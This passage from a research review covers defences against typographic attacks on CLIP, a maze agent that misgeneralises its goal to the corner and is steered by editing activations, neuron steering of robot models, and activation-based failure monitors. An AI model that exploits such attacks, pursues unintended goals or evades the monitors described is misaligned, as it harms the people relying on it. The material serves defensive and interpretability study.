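In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) reran Defense-Prefix and Hufe and colleagues' head-removal method on the same five model sizes and images. They also tested two new ways of choosing heads, both of which use a sparse dictionary trained separately on each head's output. The first looks for heads whose features respond to images with little in common, as a lettering feature would respond to both a watermark and a road sign. The second measures how much each feature depends on patches that contain text.

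The table shows accuracy averaged over the five models. The last column is for photographs to which an image editor added neon signs, billboards and the like.

| Defence | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Added signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Learned prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Heads chosen by attention (Hufe's method) | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
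| Heads chosen by image similarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Heads chosen by dependence on text | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |

The learned prefix and Hufe's method perform about equally, so locating the heads by attention brought no clear gain in accuracy over training a prompt. The new selections do better, but it is uncertain by how much. Hufe and colleagues reported higher scores for their method than this rerun found. Their score on Disentangling was 7 points higher, and their score on PAINT would be the best in the comparison.

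Liu's team also tried muting a head only on images where its output was unusually large. With heads chosen by image similarity, this cut the average loss on ordinary photographs from 1.0 point to 0.2 while keeping most of the protection. It probably wouldn't preserve CLIP's ability to read, because the heads are most active when an image contains text.

The simplest alternative Hufe and colleagues tested was to run a text detector on each photograph and blur whatever it found. On ImageNet-100 with misleading text, blurring beat their own method of removing heads by 1.7 to 10.8 points in all five models, and it changed accuracy on ordinary photographs by less than 0.3 points. But the misleading words were printed in three common fonts, which are easy to detect, and Hufe and colleagues didn't report results for handwriting. Blurring also requires running the detector on every new image, whereas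 removing heads is a one-time change that doesn't slow the model down.

Earlier researchers fine-tuned CLIP on images of typographic attacks and then averaged the old and new weights, but none of these three teams compared their method with this approach. Finding the heads took about a quarter as long as training the prompt prefix for ViT-B and 60% as long for ViT-H, but the same time for ViT-L. It also needs much less memory because it requires no gradients.

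### Layer, component or direction

The improvement from muting heads depends mainly on which heads are chosen, so knowing the layer isn't enough. Liu and colleagues muted 20 random sets of heads from the same late layers, each as large as the set they had chosen by image similarity. On the photographs with added signs, the average random set lowered accuracy in three of the five models and never raised it by more than 7.9 points. The chosen heads raised it by 12.8 to 23.3 points and beat the best random set in every model, though the margin in ViT-bigG was only 0.2 points. On ordinary photographs, muting a random set lowered accuracy by 3.9 to 11.6 points on average, depending on the model.

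Despite their prominence in the method, the sparse dictionaries do little to improve predictions of which heads matter most. Liu and colleagues muted each head alone to measure its true effect, then tested how well various scores predicted the ranking. A score that used gradients but no dictionary had a rank correlation with the true effects of 0.65 in ViT-B/16 and 0.40 in ViT-H/14. The best dictionary score reached 0.71 and 0.40. However, the dictionaries make it possible to find the heads without adding text to any images.

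The heads seem to respond to the look of writing, regardless of its meaning. In ViT-B/16, ranking them with scrambled letters gave nearly the same order as ranking them with real words. But a blank border predicted the heads' effects in that model almost as well as a border with words (about 0.55 against 0.57), so some of its "text" heads may attend to the edges of the picture. In ViT-H/14, borders without lettering predicted the effects poorly.

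Joseph and colleagues show that directions can work too. Their models and test procedure differ from Liu's, but both teams tested the learned prefix, which allows a rough comparison. Removing features in ViT-B/32 scored between 4 points below the prefix and 1 point above it. Hufe's method in ViT-B/16 scored between half a point below the prefix and 4 points above it. To settle which is better, someone would have to remove features and heads from the same model, and test the features at every layer.

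The advantage of knowing the right heads nearly disappears in vision-language models. These models usually pass the patch tokens to the language model, so protecting the CLS token doesn't stop the misleading text from influencing the answer. Liu and colleagues instead silenced the selected heads for every token in three families of models. Accuracy on questions about images with misleading text rose modestly in Gemma-3 and Qwen3-VL and hardly changed in InternVL3.5. In one test, silencing a random set of heads from the same layers worked just as well on the easy and medium questions. On the hard questions, silencing the selected heads gave 28 more correct answers out of 3,166 than silencing the random ones.

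## Agents that act on what they see

An agent receives an image, takes an action, then receives another image that depends on that action. To reach a goal, it has to represent where the goal is, so editing that representation should send it somewhere else. In 2023, researchers showed that this partly works in a small network that solves mazes. Since then, researchers have edited activations to change how high or fast a robot arm moves, and used activations to predict when a robot is about to fail.

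### A network that learned two goals

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a convolutional network that Langosco and colleagues had trained by trial and error. The network has 15 convolutional layers, receives a 64 × 64 colour image of a maze, and assigns a probability to each of five actions (a step in one of four directions, or staying put). The agent starts at the bottom left and earns a reward for reaching the cheese. In all 100,000 training mazes, the cheese was in the five-by-five squares at the top right.

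Heading for the corner therefore worked nearly as well as heading for the cheese, so training did little to favour one over the other. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent competently pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a square they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model predicted which way it would go with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The researchers conclude that cheese attracts the agent more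 when it is visually close, even if walls make the path to it long. The evidence for this is thin, because leaving out the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese lowers accuracy only to 81.7%, and in four of twelve similar networks that distance had no effect or the opposite effect.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. The researchers looked at these grids for mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels that were most active around the cheese's location.

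They tested the 11 channels with a form of activation patching, replacing the channels' activations in one maze with those from another. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, a replacement from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, even though the walls differ. Across 200 mazes, such replacements changed the most probable action at the decision square in 11% of cases, compared with 40% for replacements from mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

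A second test measured the average change in the action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. Replacing the 11 channels changed the probabilities by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26% when it was in a random place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.60% and 0.54%. So only the cheese-tracking channels were sensitive to where the cheese was. But replacing them had about 70% as much effect when the cheese hadn't moved, so they probably carry other information about the maze.

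### Drawing the agent to a chosen square

To redirect the agent, Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one of these channels, number 55, to +5.5 at the position that corresponded to a chosen square. The agent often went towards that square and ignored the real cheese. In a more systematic test, they removed the cheese, targeted every open square in turn, and computed

P = (π_1 · π_2 · … · π_t)^(1/t),

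where π_i is the probability of the correct action at step i of the shortest path to the target, and t is the number of steps. In 13 × 13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

P is a typical probability per step, so the chance of walking straight to the target can be much lower. On a ten-step path, a P of 0.647 means a chance of 0.647^10, or 1.3%, and a P of 0.695 means 2.6%. The averages also mix squares the agent reaches easily with squares it almost never reaches. P fell as the target moved further from the route between the start and the top-right corner. The edits raised P at every distance from that route, but for squares far from it, P was already low before the edits.

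Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. The researchers infer that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits that they didn't find. That is plausible, but the edits may also have done worse because one hand-set number per channel only crudely copies the pattern that real cheese produces. Copying all 11 channels from a maze with cheese on the target and measuring P would help to separate the two explanations. Even perfect control of these channels wouldn't always bring the agent to the target, since it sometimes ignores real cheese in favour of the corner.

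The researchers also subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting the resulting vector from the network's activations made the agent less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. The subtraction worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. Adding a similar vector for the corner attracted the agent there, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away.

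### A goal or a location?

These experiments show that the network represents a goal object's position partly separately from the walls, and that it uses this representation to choose actions. They don't show that the channels represent wanting the cheese. If a network stored the cheese's location in one place and how much to pursue it in another, editing the stored location would redirect the agent just as well. The finding that subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese fits this reading.

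Finding the preference itself would require changing how the agent chooses between the cheese and the corner without changing the network's representation of where they are. The corner vector comes closer to this, but it came from two versions of a maze with different walls, so it may also change what the network represents about the layout. The difference matters for monitoring because an engineer who could read the cheese's location perfectly from channel 55 still wouldn't know whether the agent was going there.

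Reading a plan would be more informative. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* examines a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Some of the network's channels represent planned moves. High activation at a square in one of these channels means a box there will be pushed in that channel's direction. The network extends these plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a plan and erase its last few steps, so an alternative can replace them.

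### Steering a robot arm

A vision-language-action model starts as a vision-language model, and further training on recorded robot movements teaches it to output actions. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered two of these, OpenVLA and π0-FAST, by editing neurons in the feedforward parts of the language model. The output of such a part is

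FFN(x) = Σ a_i(x)·w_i,

where a_i(x) is the activation of neuron i and w_i is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. Comparing w_i with the model's output vectors shows which words the neuron promotes. One neuron in π0-FAST, for example, promotes "slow", "slowest" and "calm". To steer the robot, the researchers chose a group of neurons with related words and set their activations to a fixed value, whatever the camera showed.

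A simulation experiment compared the effects of editing "fast" and "slow" neurons in OpenVLA on ten household tasks. The arm moved 28% further per step on average with the fast neurons edited than with the slow ones, though the difference varied a lot with the number of neurons and the strength of the edit. Without a comparison to the unedited model, we can't tell whether editing the fast neurons sped the arm up or editing the slow ones slowed it down.

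The researchers also tested where in OpenVLA to intervene, using neurons associated with "up". Editing neurons from the second half of the layers moved the arm by an average of 0.086 along the measured axis, compared with 0.007 for the first half and 0.098 for neurons from the whole network. This suggests that late layers are the better place to steer, although each test used different neurons, and the early ones may have been a poorer match for "up".

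For the test on a real robot, Häon and colleagues fine-tuned π0-FAST on recordings in which people had moved a toy at different heights or speeds, with instructions that never mentioned either. They then edited six neurons at a time. If they numbered the neurons in layer order, 21 of the 24 they used are in roughly the last quarter of the network. Over ten runs each, the "low" neurons produced the lowest movements and the "slow" neurons the slowest. Six random neurons had little effect. The "high" and "fast" neurons also made little difference, perhaps because the robot already moved high and fast by default.

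In the speed test, however, the robot carried out only the unedited actions, while the researchers recorded what the edited model would have done at each step. This makes the versions easy to compare, but it doesn't show how a steered robot would behave once its slower movements had changed what the camera saw. Adding a word such as "slow" to the instruction had a weaker effect than editing neurons, but this was a fairly weak baseline because the fine-tuning instructions had never used such words. Häon and colleagues also warn that a neuron's meaning can shift between models and tasks, and that a group of neurons might mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

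Later researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find better targets than single neurons. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) reports that Swann and colleagues found some features specific to one recording and others that represented general movements or meanings, and that they could steer a robot's behaviour with some individual features.

### Where the target object appears

Häon's edits changed the style of a movement. Redirecting a robot to a different object, as Mini and colleagues redirected their agent, would first require finding where the model represents the object. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports linear probes for the positions of the gripper and the target object at every layer of a model that has a separate network, called the action expert, for producing actions. The gripper's position was readable from the first layer.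 The target's position formed between layers 12 and 21 of the vision-language part, on the instruction tokens and the final token, and was readable in the action expert from layer 18.

To score the probes, the researchers subtracted the average position for each house in the test set, so a probe that had only learned where objects tend to be in a particular house would gain nothing. The action expert gets all its information about the target object from the vision-language part, but it represented the target less accurately. Some precision is evidently lost between the two, or at least becomes harder to read linearly.

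*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) also places the weakness of such models late, in the action pathway. Its probes could decode grounding, the connection between an instruction and the scene, with over 99% accuracy. This rules out missing information as the cause. But a probe can succeed at a layer where the model no longer uses the information it decodes, as with the same-or-different judgment in CLIP.

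### Predicting that a robot will fail

A monitor can use a model's activations to predict a failure if they reliably look different beforehand, even if we don't know how the model uses them. *SAFE* (2025) trained a monitor on successful and failed runs of several tasks, then tested it on other tasks. At each step, the monitor reads the final layer of a robot model and outputs a failure score.

Their main measure was the chance that a failed run receives a higher score than a successful one. Random guessing would give 50%. On new tasks in simulation, the better of two versions averaged 78%, compared with 74% for the best method that only measured distances between activations. On a real robot arm, no method exceeded 64% on new tasks. The researchers suspect that the failures there were too varied to have a common signature.

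In one simulator, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs always last longest, and a monitor could detect every failure from elapsed time alone. This work therefore compares runs only up to the length of the shortest run for each task. The same control would be useful for any monitor of task progress.

The researchers set the alarm threshold using successful runs of familiar tasks and a chosen false-alarm rate, such as 10%. The method guarantees that rate only if new runs resemble the old ones. On new tasks, false alarms exceeded the chosen rate on three of five benchmarks. In two examples from the real robot, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper, although the researchers say it may come before the failure.

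### How many failures it catches in time

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured timing directly by using a chatbot to mark when each mistake became apparent in videos of the failed runs. Their monitor, VLA-TuG, trains only on the part of a failed run before that moment, so that it learns what precedes a failure rather than what a failed run looks like. It reads layer 16 of the GR00T-N1.7 model or layer 18 of π0.5.

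The table shows the percentage of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Sounding the alarm at random at the start of a run would score 20. The last column gives the best score among the competing methods, which include the earlier SAFE monitor.

| Test | Familiar tasks | New tasks | Best rival on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75.1 | 47.9 | 40.2 |
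| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 70.5 | 47.4 | 51.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 67.9 | 40.2 | 42.3 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar parts | 67.0 | 47.0 | 46.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 67.8 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Real robot | 47.6 | 25.8 | 25.1 |

VLA-TuG clearly leads only in the first and fifth rows. On the real robot, its score for a new task is not far above the 20 that random alarms would get. "In time" is also a lenient standard. An alarm counts even if it comes at the moment of failure, so the scores don't show how many alarms leave a person or backup system enough time to react.

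Podolinsky and colleagues also calibrate the threshold to meet two targets at once, a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures caught in time. If the data can't support both, the method returns no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 runs for most targets. When it returned one, the false-alarm target held on new tasks in 40% to 86% of runs, depending on the target. An older method that always returns a threshold met its target in at most 21% of runs. Part of that difference may come from leaving out the hardest cases, but returning no threshold is still safer than returning one that gives false assurance.

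The usefulness of an alarm also depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose the robot fails in 10 of 100 runs, and the monitor catches 60% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 20%. The monitor then raises 6 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so only a quarter of its alarms are correct. If the robot failed in half of its runs, three quarters would be correct.

The drop between familiar and new tasks supports an objection in *ActProbe* (2026), which argues that monitors that read internal activations transfer poorly because those activations mix the appearance of a scene with the robot's behaviour. The ActProbe monitor uses only the robot's actions, but in tests by Podolinsky and colleagues it scored between 14 and 30 on new tasks, well below VLA-TuG. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines the two sources, measuring how far the last layer's activations are from those in the fine-tuning data and whether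 successive plans agree. It needs no examples of failure.

These results don't show which layer is best to monitor. SAFE uses only the last layer, and Podolinsky and colleagues say they didn't compare layers systematically. They also average the tokens from each camera before passing them to the monitor. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a study of five robot models in which averaging over tokens destroyed information needed for acting, so a monitor that keeps the tokens separate might do better.

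An alarm is more useful if it also indicates what is going wrong. VLA-TuG predicts which of ten kinds of failure is coming. On new tasks, its top prediction beat always choosing the most common kind by up to 79% in simulation, but by only 8% on the real robot. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) flag unusual changes in sparse-autoencoder features and use the features that changed most to describe the problem. They interpret the features partly by steering them and observing how the robot's actions change.

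Podolinsky and colleagues also demonstrated how a robot's mistake could be corrected after an alarm. In one example, a robot was about to drop a bowl into the wrong side of a dish rack. The monitor paused it, a nudge moved the gripper towards the correct side, and the robot finished the task. The correction moved the arm directly, without changing the model's activations. The researchers present such cases as demonstrations and didn't measure how often these corrections succeed.
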